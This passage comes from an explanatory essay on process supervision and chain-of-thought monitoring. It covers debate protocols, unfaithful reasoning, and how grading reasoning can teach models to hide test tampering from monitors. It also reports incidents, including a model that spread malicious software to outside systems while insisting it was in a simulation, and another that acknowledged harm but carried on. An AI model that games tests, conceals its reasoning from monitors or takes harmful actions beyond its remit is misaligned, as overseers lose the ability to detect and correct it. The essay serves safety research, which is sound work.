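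The guarantee for Bob only covers an average over many questions, so Alice could still win some debates with a wrong answer. The bound on Bob's computation also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, so that number must stay small. And although the proof shows that a good Bob exists, it builds Bob with a procedure that needs the correct answers and can't be run in practice, so training would have to find one.

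Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to do this with questions about long passages. They trained two copies of a small language model as prover and estimator, with larger models checking the simplest claims. Training consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning. Instead, the models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative behavior. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what models can learn in training, and say that model size isn't the only cause. But the trained models had only one billion parameters and may have been too weak to divide up a long passage sensibly, so the experiment is weak evidence about larger ones.

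*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Google DeepMind, 2026) provides more encouraging evidence. The researchers trained language models on mathematics problems, using rewards from another model acting as judge. When they trained a single model this way, the judge's rewards kept rising while accuracy rose briefly and then fell. Training by debate reduced this problem. This is evidence that an opponent makes a judge harder to game, but it doesn't show whether debate can handle a flaw that neither side can find.

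### How many errors an argument can survive

The first guarantee depends on stability. Let $z$ be the correct answers to the subclaims, $z'$ a set of answers that may contain errors, and $M$ the rule that combines the answers into a conclusion. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\epsilon > 0$,

$$P(z'_i \neq z_i) \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every } i \quad \text{implies} \quad P\big(M(z') \neq M(z)\big) \le \rho\,\epsilon.$$

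In words, if each answer is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho$ times that, however the errors are related. (An early version of the paper defined stability differently, which made its main theorem wrong. A revision of July 2026 corrects both.)

The table applies this definition to three arguments with 99 steps each. The last column is based on an assumed 1% chance that a grader is wrong about each step.

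| What the conclusion needs | Errors needed to overturn it | $\rho$ | Guaranteed chance that the conclusion is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 claims to be true | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| A majority to be true, when 50 are | 1 | 50 | 50% |
| A majority to be true, when 66 are | 17 | about 4 | 96% |

The first argument is like the 100-step chain, which fails if it contains a single mistake. The third could be a review in which two thirds of the studies support a drug. Its conclusion can hold despite many mistakes, even though the graders are equally good in both cases.

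Under prover-estimator debate, Alice tends to lose when she uses an unstable argument, even if it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, since the protocol can't distinguish correct unstable arguments from false ones. It therefore makes long, false chains of reasoning lose rather than repairing them, and true ones can lose too.

Li and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, have since shown that a better protocol wouldn't avoid this drawback unless it used human judgment differently. In their version, Bob can win immediately by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues there. If Alice falsely claims that two thirds of the published papers support her, she must be misrepresenting at least a quarter of the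 papers she counts, so picking one of the papers she counts at random exposes her at least a quarter of the time.

If a debate has $d$ levels, one run catches a wrong answer with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. With $\rho = 4$ and three levels, that probability is at least 1 in 64, so about 190 runs would catch a wrong answer at least 95% of the time. Reading everything could mean checking 99³, or about 970,000, bottom-level claims. Unlike the earlier guarantee, this one applies to each question separately, and honesty is the best strategy for both sides whatever the other does. It assumes that the person who judges the final claim is right.

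They also proved that no protocol that uses human judgment only for verdicts can do substantially better. If every claim at every level has to be true, $\rho$ is 99 and debate takes almost as much work as checking all 970,000 claims. The number of errors an argument can contain and still support its conclusion therefore limits how far anyone can reduce the human checking it needs.

### Deduction, evidence and plans

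In a strict deduction, true premises and valid steps guarantee a true conclusion, however many steps there are, but a reader's small doubts about whether each step is valid still add up. A reader who is 99% sure of each of 100 steps should be only about 37% sure that all of them are valid, if the chances of error are independent. Mathematicians have sometimes believed faulty proofs for years. Formal proof checking removes most of this doubt where it is available. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could provide machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use debate for claims that depend on noisy evidence.

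Noisy evidence can be safer than it looks if there is a lot of it and no single item decides the result. The objection is most serious for long chains of uncertain steps, because a single error overturns the conclusion and no program can check the steps. Many practical plans depend on such chains. For example, a plan to develop a drug may assume that a protein causes the disease, that a compound blocks the protein, that patients tolerate the compound, and that the benefit is large enough to matter.

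A policy can sometimes support a fragile conclusion with more than one argument. Three independent 100-step arguments, each with a 37% chance of being entirely right, would include at least one sound argument about 75% of the time. But some questions have only one good line of argument. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by any argument that is small enough to search for flaws or robust enough to survive them.

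### Grading the whole as well as the steps

One fix is to have someone grade the complete argument as well as the individual steps. That grader could check whether words keep the same meaning throughout, whether important evidence is missing and whether the approved actions are dangerous together. This should catch many of the cases above. The grader wouldn't find a hidden flaw in an obfuscated argument, but could reject the argument for being too fragile.

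A person can grade a whole argument on how well it supports its conclusion without knowing whether the conclusion is true, and can grade a whole plan before anyone carries it out. In practice, though, it is hard to judge the reasoning separately from the result. Rahman and colleagues found that a judge who knew the correct answer tended to excuse flawed steps in solutions that reached it. When there is no answer key, a grader who already finds the conclusion plausible may be just as lenient.

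If the overall grade counts toward the earlier steps, it rewards the policy for choosing early steps that will make the final argument look good, such as searching only where favorable evidence is likely. Gemini wrote ten copies of an easy test for the same reason. Counting the overall grade only toward the last step removes this incentive, but then the grade no longer trains the policy to gather evidence fairly at the start.

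A compromise is to judge each step with the full record in view but reward only that step. A judge who saw the software agent's earlier permissions could refuse its request to change the monitoring program. The judge could also limit each argument's total chance of error. With a limit of 5%, an argument could contain 50 steps that each have a 0.1% chance of being wrong, but only five that each have a 1% chance.

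A judge who rereads the record so far at each of 100 steps reads 5,050 steps in total instead of 100. For a task of fixed length, halving the length of the steps roughly doubles the total reading, so the small steps that Farquhar and colleagues recommend would take a lot of reading to judge this way.

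## When the written reasoning does not produce the answer

A judge who approves every step and the argument as a whole is approving only text. If the model would have given the same answer whatever it had written first, rewarding the text would improve the text without changing what produces the answer.

To state the objection exactly, let a model respond to a question $q$ by writing its reasoning $t$ and then giving an answer $a$ with probability $P(a \mid q, t)$. The reasoning is idle if the answer doesn't depend on it:

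$$P(a \mid q, t) = P(a \mid q, t') \quad \text{for any two texts } t \text{ and } t'.$$

When the written reasoning $t$ does not produce the answer, rewarding $t$ can't affect the answer through the reasoning. Training may still change the answers as a side effect, because the same network writes both, but nothing directs that change toward better answers. If developers also reward correct answers, the answers can improve, but that improvement comes from outcome supervision.

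Written reasoning can also affect the answer in some steps but not others. Suppose a model writes 20 steps, settles its answer after the eighth, and its reward is the average of its step scores. If every step scores 0.6, the reward is 0.6. The model can raise it to 0.78 by rewriting the last 12 steps so that they score 0.9, without changing any of its answers.

### Computing an answer and justifying one

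When a model multiplies two long numbers in writing, it records partial products and adds them up. Changing a partial product changes the total, so the answer depends on the written text. A model asked for Australia's capital may have the answer before it writes a word, in which case a paragraph on why the capital isn't Sydney only justifies that answer. Every step can be true in both cases, so a grader can't tell from reading the steps whether they produced the answer.

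Researchers use two standard tests. They plant a hint in the question and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint when the model follows it, or they alter the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. These tests detect different faults. For example, a hint might lead a model to write a slanted derivation and then take its answer from that derivation. Editing the derivation would change the answer, showing that the model uses it, but a grader reading it would never learn about the hint.

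In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that biases in prompts swayed models' answers without appearing in the models' explanations. The same year, Lanham and colleagues cut short or corrupted the reasoning of Claude models and found that its influence on the answer varied greatly between tasks.

### Hints that models follow but don't mention

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known hint test in 2025, planting six types of hint in multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their results and repeats the test on more models. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that disclosed it. Models taught by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

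Young tested 12 models with publicly available weights, including several released between late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each type of hint, which always favored the same wrong option. Young kept the 10,276 cases in which a model switched to that option and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. The reasoning did so in 69.7% of cases, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models.

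The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier figure. Young's hints were more explicit, his judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgment, and the model may have changed.

The method of judging also matters. Young ran a second classifier, which looked for telltale words and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of models.

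| Hint | Acknowledged, Claude as judge | Acknowledged, word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |

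The gap for the professor is probably large because the word search counts any mention of an expert's belief, while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on that belief. A model can mention the professor and still present its choice as the result of its own analysis.

In a rougher comparison using only keywords, the models acknowledged hints about 87.5% of the time in their private reasoning and 28.6% of the time in their final answers. A developer who grades only the explanation in the final answer would miss most of the hints that the models acknowledge in private.

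Correct hints are a harder problem for process supervision than wrong ones. If a hint is wrong, the argument for its answer must contain an error or a gap, which a careful grader might find. If the hint is correct, the model can take the answer from the professor, write a flawless derivation and earn full marks for both its steps and its answer. Neither reward discourages the model from trusting the next professor's hint, which may be wrong. Young cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 by Cornish and Rogers in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

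These tests show that graders often don't see a consideration that changed the answer. Researchers can find out whether the rest of the reasoning affected the answer only by changing that reasoning and checking whether the answer changes too.

### Reasoning written after the answer has settled

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, cut a model's reasoning short at different points and made the model answer immediately. They also gave the partial text to a second model, which reported any answer the text had reached. If the first model can already give its final answer when the second finds no conclusion in the text, the first is writing as though it were still undecided.

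On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, this happened often in both DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. The forced answers predicted the final answers with high accuracy from the start, long before the reader could identify the final answers. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, both methods started near chance and improved together.

Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the model and the reader improved over the course of the text. A difference near 0 means that further reasoning helped both about equally. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.505 on MMLU and 0.010 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.334 on MMLU and 0.185 on GPQA-Diamond, so even on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, its text tracked its progress less closely than DeepSeek-R1's did.

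Researchers also stopped the models early when the models' internal activations indicated a confident answer. This removed up to 80% of the text on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. A grader scoring the complete solutions would have given much of the reward to steps that made almost no difference to accuracy.

*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reports that even on harder benchmarks, models wrote between 32% and 67% of their reasoning after their answer had changed for the last time.

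Some of that later text may have been useful checking. Researchers can identify the last change only in hindsight, and a check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged. Boppana and colleagues also found that backtracking and sudden realizations occurred almost only in responses where the model's internal confidence shifted a lot. Such passages usually weren't staged, although they didn't reliably coincide with the shift.

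### A model that kept writing that it was in a simulation

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected. In the incident that concerned Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

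Throughout the incident, Mythos 5 wrote that its surroundings were simulated. It described 72% of the results of its actions as part of the simulation, did not address whether 27% were real, and clearly recognized only 1% as signs of the real internet. When Anthropic showed the same results one at a time to separate copies of the model, without the preceding text, the copies judged 79% to be real.

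At one point the model wrote that a website's defenses looked like those of the real internet, and that publishing the software there would be a real attack and "not okay". It then concluded that it was probably in a simulation. The first two steps deserve good marks. The third is wrong, but a grader who had read the testers' instructions would have had a reason to accept it. Every later step that assumed the simulation would have looked consistent with it.

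A step grader would therefore probably have scored much of this reasoning well. Anthropic ran a similar test, using new monitors to look for sabotage and extreme recklessness in the models' reasoning during the incidents. The monitors caught the other incidents but would have missed this one, because they treated the model's claim that nothing was real as true. Anthropic had drawn a similar conclusion in July from a preliminary reading of the reasoning, and now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what the model believed.

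Reading the full record helps a judge notice actions that are dangerous in combination, but here the record included the model's own misreading of the evidence. A judge who first assessed each result without the model's commentary would have had a better chance of reading the evidence correctly.

Even a perfect grader might not have changed what the model did. Anthropic edited the evidence to look more real, then reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the software. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to publish the software instead.

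The written reasoning mattered much more in another of the incidents, which involved an internal research model of similar ability. When Anthropic reran that model from a late point in the record without adding to its reasoning, it backed down in 5.5% of reruns. It backed down in every rerun when Anthropic began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and in none when the reasoning began with a statement that the internet was simulated.

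The objection fits Mythos 5 much better than the other model, but even for Mythos 5 the evidence is indirect. Anthropic changed what the model saw, whereas process supervision would change its parameters. A penalty for unsupported claims about simulation might have altered the model's behavior as well as its wording. Anthropic also found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading.

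Honest reasoning didn't guarantee better conduct either. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari describes a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute investigated. Investigators repeatedly told Mythos 5 that its targets were real people unrelated to the test. When they asked about the risk of harm, it often acknowledged the risk but carried on.

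### Why hard tasks require writing

The best reply to the objection is that models can't do hard tasks without writing out intermediate steps. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can take before it produces the next token. Writing down an intermediate result lets the model continue from it, so when a task has more dependent steps than that limit, the model has to use the text to reach the answer.

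OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) is the broadest evidence for this reply. It describes 13 evaluations, with 24 test environments in total, that measure how well a monitor can predict a model's behavior. Some change the model's situation and test whether the monitor can see why the behavior changed. Others use problems with few valid solutions, such as a math problem that can be solved only with one of a few theorems. Experts list the solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. A third group tests whether the monitor can predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

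OpenAI found that most leading reasoning models can be monitored fairly well, though not perfectly. In almost every environment, reading the chain of thought worked much better than reading only actions and answers, and models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasons at length can be easier to monitor than an equally capable larger model that reasons briefly, which fits the idea that larger models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

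The exception was Scruples, an environment that tests for reasoning about whether to please the user, where monitors did very poorly. Young's models also acknowledged social pressure less often than rule-breaking hints. Deciding to agree with somebody takes little computation, so a model can do it without writing out the reasoning.

Guan, Wang and colleagues later corrected part of this work in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026). In the tests that changed a model's situation, the original study had kept every problem on which the change seemed to have an effect. With only 30 samples for each condition, many of those effects were noise. The new method selects problems using 60% of the samples and measures monitorability on the rest. One training run had appeared to make deliberate underperformance harder to detect, but that result was an artifact of the old selection method.

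Guan and colleagues also explain why written reasoning doesn't have to be complete to be useful to a monitor. A model doing long multiplication may skip the line 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor or step grader who knows that fact can still follow the reasoning. But a monitor needs only enough clues to predict the model's behavior, while process supervision needs the graded steps to help cause it. Most of this evidence also comes from reasoning that developers hadn't graded, and grading could change what models write.

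Models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. *Astra can do a concerning amount with no chain of thought*, a forum post from September 2026, tested models on problems they had to answer immediately. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, managed about 7.2 dependent arithmetic steps at a 50% success rate, compared with 4.1 for the next best models. In one problem, Astra started with 12 and applied six rules, each depending on the last result. The results were 3, 8, 4, 2, 1 and 10, and Astra correctly answered 10 without writing the intermediate ones. None of the next 35 models solved the problem.

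Astra's lead was smaller on chains of facts, at 3.6 facts against 2.8. The post warns that its exact figures depend on choices in the analysis, but their direction agrees with OpenAI's own findings. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Astra's system card, which reports significantly lower monitorability at most output lengths, so shorter reasoning can't explain the whole decline.

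OpenAI thinks the risk of Astra evading its monitors may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Seven steps is still far fewer than a long proof or a large program needs, so the reply holds for such tasks.

### Which tasks the objection covers

The objection is strong when the model can perform all the dependent steps in a decision without writing them down. Examples are recalling a fact, choosing between two responses, agreeing with a user and judging whether an email is appropriate. The objection is weak for long calculations and proofs, where each step uses earlier results that the model couldn't have worked out without writing. Its strength also depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues could extract the final answer earlier in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 than in that of smaller models trained to imitate it, so a developer who found that written reasoning mattered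 in one model would have to test its successor too.

This is a problem for process supervision because many of the exposed tasks lack an answer key, and step grading is supposed to be most useful on such tasks. Developers can sometimes force the answer to depend on the written reasoning. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a model translates a question into a program and the program's output becomes the answer, but many open-ended questions can't be translated this way. Ought's systems make the answer depend on the text more loosely. If the part that weighs the evidence on iron supplements receives only what the earlier parts wrote about each study, their text has to influence the advice, although the last part could still use information about iron from its training.

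Long tasks also contain short decisions. Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions in its incident, and much of the technical work probably depended on written reasoning. But deciding whether to proceed against a target that might be real took far less computation, and that decision most needed supervision.

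## What happens to written reasoning when it is graded during training

Even when a model's written reasoning produces its answer and shows its plans, the reasoning may stop showing those plans once training rewards it for looking good. Advocates expected process supervision to make models easier to oversee, but the objection is that it can make them harder to oversee. In 2023, OpenAI promoted training models to write reasoning that people endorse, but in September 2026 it advised developers to keep automated graders from seeing the reasoning at all.

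### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Suppose a policy has to repair a program so that its tests pass. It can fix the program or tamper with the tests, and when it tampers, it usually writes about it in its chain of thought. The developers add a monitor that reads the chain of thought, and they give a reward only if the tests pass and the monitor finds no sign of cheating.

| What the policy does | What it writes | Do the tests pass? | Does the monitor object? | Reward |
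|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the program | Describes the fix | Yes | No | 1 |
| Tampers with the tests | Describes the tampering | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Tampers with the tests | Leaves the tampering out | Yes | No | 1 |

A policy that loses reward for openly tampering can stop tampering or stop writing about it, and both changes earn the same reward.

The result can depend on how long training continues. In a standard idealization, which charges a policy for moving away from its starting point, training with strength $s$ changes the share $w_i$ of each behavior according to its expected reward $r_i$:

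$$w_i(s) = \frac{w_i(0)\, e^{s r_i}}{\sum_j w_j(0)\, e^{s r_j}}.$$

In a made-up example, honest repairs succeed 30% of the time and tampering always makes the tests pass. The policy starts with 50% honest attempts, 49% tampering that it writes about and 1% tampering that it doesn't.

| Training strength | Tampering without the monitor's penalty | Tampering with the penalty | Share of that tampering that the text reveals |
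|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 98% |
| 2 | 80% | 38% | 87% |
| 4 | 94% | 38% | 47% |
| 6 | 99% | 60% | 11% |

At first the penalty reduces tampering to below its starting level, and far below what it would have been without the penalty. Meanwhile, attempts that combine tampering with innocent text earn full reward and grow from 1% of all attempts to 20% at strength 4 and 53% at strength 6. The monitor raises fewer alarms at every stage, so a developer who watched only the alarms would think training was going well throughout.

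The calculation assumes the policy never gets better at honest repairs. If it learned to succeed 95% of the time, tampering would gain it little. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks the policy can't yet do honestly.

### OpenAI's experiment

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment of this kind at OpenAI, described in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They first measured how useful ungraded reasoning was for detecting cheating. While OpenAI was training a frontier reasoning model on programming tasks, an older model, GPT-4o, checked the new model's work. On two widespread forms of cheating, GPT-4o caught 95% of cases when it could read the chain of thought and 60% when it saw only the actions and outputs. Its flags helped the researchers find and repair flaws in the training tasks during the run.

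Baker and colleagues then tested whether the same monitor could also be used to train the cheating away. They gave a less advanced model small codebases with failing tests. They instructed it not to edit the tests, but nothing prevented it from doing so. A program could then identify cheating by undoing any edits to the tests and rerunning them.

When the policy was rewarded only for passing tests, it cheated more and more as training went on. But it cheated openly, and by halfway through training, a monitor reading only its chain of thought caught almost every case. In a second run, the policy also had to avoid triggering the monitor. The second policy produced more genuine solutions and cheated less overall than the first, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it.

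Baker and colleagues also compared training against the monitor with training without it and using it only as a filter afterwards. The filter discarded any attempt the monitor flagged and let the policy try again, up to 32 times. Early in training, the policy trained against the monitor produced more genuine solutions than the filtered policy and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through, cheating began to rise quickly among its accepted solutions, while it stayed low for the filtered policy. By the middle of training, however, the filtered policy often used up its 32 attempts without producing one that passed the filter.

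So pressure helped when it was light but did damage when it was strong. A developer can catch the shift from help to damage in time only with a separate measure of true performance, as with stopping a PRM run early. But a developer who already has a program that detects cheating has much less need for a monitor.

The evidence comes from one kind of task, and the cheating was very simple. The monitor in this experiment had no access to the policy's actions, which would have revealed much of the cheating. Baker and colleagues think more complex cheating may be harder to carry out without written reasoning about it, though they expect models to get better at doing this.

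They describe rewarding a model for satisfying such a monitor as a form of process supervision, and say it complicates Ought's view that the method is safe by construction. Their monitor judged the reasoning as a whole and looked for cheating, whereas a typical PRM judges each step and looks for errors. The objection applies to both because both make the reward depend on what the text looks like. The amount of damage depends on what the grader penalizes and what else the policy is rewarded for.

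### When the rewards for text and result conflict

Other experiments have put training pressure on reasoning without making it less informative. In 2026, researchers proposed an explanation for these mixed findings that divides the total reward into a part that depends on the text and a part that depends on the result. The two parts conflict if no high-scoring text could describe what the policy has to do to get a good result. In the tampering example, the tests reward tampering and the monitor rewards text that doesn't mention it, so a policy that accurately describes its tampering can't get both rewards.

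Many rewards for text don't create this problem. If developers reward a model for writing only in capital letters, it can still describe any plan in capitals, so the reward shouldn't affect monitorability. The reward for the text and the reward for the answer can even support each other. In a long calculation, penalizing wrong steps teaches the model to write correct ones, which it then uses to reach the answer.

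The researchers tested their prediction on two tasks, planting backdoors in code and keeping track of a series of coin flips. A reward for brevity conflicted with the coin task because the policy could no longer spell out what it was tracking. Monitorability fell under conflicting rewards and stayed high under the others. The conflicting rewards were also harder to learn, which may be why some earlier experiments with them found no drop in monitorability.

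The distinction favors step grading in mathematics, where good steps and right answers mostly go together. It helps less elsewhere, because an unnoticed flaw in the outcome reward can create a conflict. Suppose a grader rewards programming steps that look relevant and honest. If the tests are sound, this grader and the outcome reward favor the same behavior. If the policy learns to fool the tests, the two rewards begin to conflict, even though the developers haven't changed either of them. The developers could predict the damage only if they already knew about the flaw, and reading ungraded reasoning is one of their best ways to find it.

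### Anthropic's accidental exposures

Anthropic and OpenAI have both accidentally let graders see reasoning while training models they later released. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a 2026 forum post, describes three cases at Anthropic. With Claude Opus 4, the company seems not to have decided whether to avoid grading the reasoning. With Claude Opus 4.6, a technical error exposed a very small number of chains of thought to graders, mostly near the end of training. A separate error exposed the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Commenters added that this error also affected Opus 4.7 and, to a much smaller extent, Opus 4.8.

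Exposing a chain of thought to the grader doesn't necessarily affect the reward. Anthropic said that the 8% of episodes came from three areas: operating graphical interfaces, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. One commenter argued that such tasks are judged by whether the model completed them, so the grader would have had no reason to react to the reasoning. Another replied that a model acting as grader would naturally mark down a stated intention to cheat. The second view seems more plausible wherever a language model gave the score, but the published details don't show how often that happened.

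There is little direct evidence of damage. According to one comment, Opus 4.8's system card reports no significant change from Opus 4.7 in monitorability tests or in the ability to carry out hidden tasks unnoticed. For Opus 4.7, 7.8% of episodes were affected. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison can't rule out an effect. The post expresses more concern about the company's procedures than about these models, and it notes that Anthropic's risk report didn't rely much on readable reasoning.

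An audit of 100 random episodes would almost certainly have found the larger error. It affected 8% of episodes, so the chance of missing it would have been 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. The earlier error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so the same audit would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it. For errors that rare, the post suggests an automated test in which developers change only the chain of thought and check whether the reward changes.

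### What OpenAI's tests could detect

OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded chains of thought by building a system that detects when graders can see them and running it on past training. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, examines OpenAI's account in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026). Redwood saw a draft of OpenAI's post before publication, and OpenAI revised it in response to Redwood's criticisms.

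In some of the training of recent models, OpenAI used language models as graders that could read the chain of thought of the model being trained. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader with this access scored 1.5% of the trajectories, or complete attempts. Based on several tests, OpenAI concluded that this had probably not substantially affected monitorability.

OpenAI first checked whether seeing the reasoning changed the grader's scores. Graders with and without access to the chain of thought agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly. OpenAI then looked at a monitorability score from its earlier evaluations, which stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. It also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but did not repeat it for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Finally, it ran experiments that deliberately put pressure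 on features of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded. These amounts of training didn't produce the changes being tested for, and all but one of the experiments involved more graded samples than any of the released models.

Redwood Research largely agrees with OpenAI. Its reviewer says the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models. The tests rule out a large, easily measured effect, but not a small, specific one.

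Suppose the policy mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowers its score only in those. That is 0.1% of 1.5%, or 15 trajectories in a million. (The review states a figure ten times as high, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) Comparing graders wouldn't reveal such a rare difference. The monitorability score might not change either, because the rest of the reasoning would be as informative as before. But over a long enough run, the policy could learn to leave that goal out of its reasoning.

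Whether a run is long enough for grading to damage the chain of thought depends on the run's size, which OpenAI doesn't disclose. Redwood's reviewer guesses that the whole run might have used ten trillion tokens. If the chain of thought changed the grader's verdict 1% of the time in 1.5% of the run, training would have put pressure on the chain of thought over 1.5 billion tokens. That may be more than in almost any published experiment on how fast such damage appears. OpenAI's own experiments partly address this concern, but they tested features such as expressed confidence, and a rare mention of a bad goal might disappear at a different rate.

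The reviewer puts the chance that training suppressed something like this at perhaps 3%. Even then, he expects that the model's reasoning would usually reveal an attempt to do something damaging. The greater loss would be evidence about the model's goals, and developers might never learn that training had removed it. His confidence also depends on trusting OpenAI, and he says the published evidence would not convince a reader who suspected the company of reporting selectively.

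The accidents are thus weak evidence against the objection. Graders saw a good deal of reasoning during production training, and nobody has found a clear loss of monitorability. But in most of these accidents the reasoning may have had little or no effect on the reward, whereas process supervision deliberately makes the reward depend on it.

### How well models can control their reasoning

When a model's reasoning is graded, the model can respond only by changing what it writes. Early in 2026 there was encouraging evidence that models are bad at this. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (2026) tested 13 reasoning models on standard benchmark problems with an added instruction about the chain of thought, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain words. The models followed the instruction between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time.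 They often continued to break it even after noting in their reasoning that they were failing to comply.

Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell with longer reasoning and with reinforcement learning. One open model with seven billion parameters lost more than 90% of its control during training in mathematics. Telling models that someone was monitoring them increased their control only slightly.

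A model's ability to control its reasoning when instructed to, within a single task, is a rough guide to whether that reasoning will drift toward text that scores well over millions of graded attempts. The policy that Baker and colleagues trained didn't need this ability, because training selected the reasoning that scored well. OpenAI similarly cautions that direct training pressure could reduce monitorability even in models with little control over their reasoning.

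The encouraging result held for about six months. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. Sol had done so in 16.1% of them, and an earlier model, GPT-5.5 Thinking, in only 1.7%. The increase appeared on all three sets of questions and for all eight kinds of instruction. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra complied on 93% of samples and Sol on 48%. In both evaluations, control still weakened as the reasoning got longer.

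### Why Astra became harder to monitor

Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's even when nobody asks it to hide anything. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra's shorter chains of thought, which are sometimes almost empty and more often lack the evidence a monitor needs. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, the gap largely closed in three of the test environments. Astra remained harder to monitor in two others, one about destructive actions and one about health questions.

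Monitors that saw only the actions and final outputs were an exception. They did better on Astra than on Sol, though some of that improvement came from quirks of the tests.

The institute's results suggest one reason Astra can write less. Without any written reasoning, Astra could solve half of the competition problems that take a person about 31 minutes. For Sol, the equivalent figure was under 4 minutes. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. It did not test whether Astra evades monitors in practice and made no claim about how easy Astra is to monitor overall.

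If grading had caused the decline, that would matter a great deal for process supervision. Tomek Korbak, a researcher at OpenAI, says it didn't. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a 2026 commentary, quotes him attributing the decline to a jump in intelligence rather than direct pressure on the reasoning or changes in the model's architecture. It accepts that ability explains much of the decline but argues that the decline is too large for ability to explain all of it. OpenAI had found earlier that reinforcement learning reduces control over reasoning, but Astra has more control after more training.

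The commentary also discusses recurrent depth, an architectural change that lets a model do more computation before it writes each token. OpenAI considers its effect on Astra's monitorability minimal so far. Several safety experts told Fortune (*Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture*, 2026) that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique much further.

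If Korbak is right, leaving reasoning ungraded is not enough to keep it informative. This weakens the objection in one way, since developers have less to lose by grading reasoning that would have become uninformative anyway. But it also strengthens the objection, because the reasoning that remains informative is harder to replace, and a model with more control over its text can probably adapt to a grader more quickly. The reasons to avoid grading seem stronger for now, since chains of thought still add a lot to what monitors can detect.

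Training can also shape reasoning that nobody grades. When developers reward a model's final outputs, the effects can spread to its chain of thought. Companies also train new models on text from older ones, which may pass on habits the older models picked up when their reasoning was graded. Redwood Research's reviewer thinks either influence could matter more than OpenAI's small amount of accidental grading, and warns against treating a ban on grading as sufficient.

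### Leaving reasoning ungraded as a safety measure

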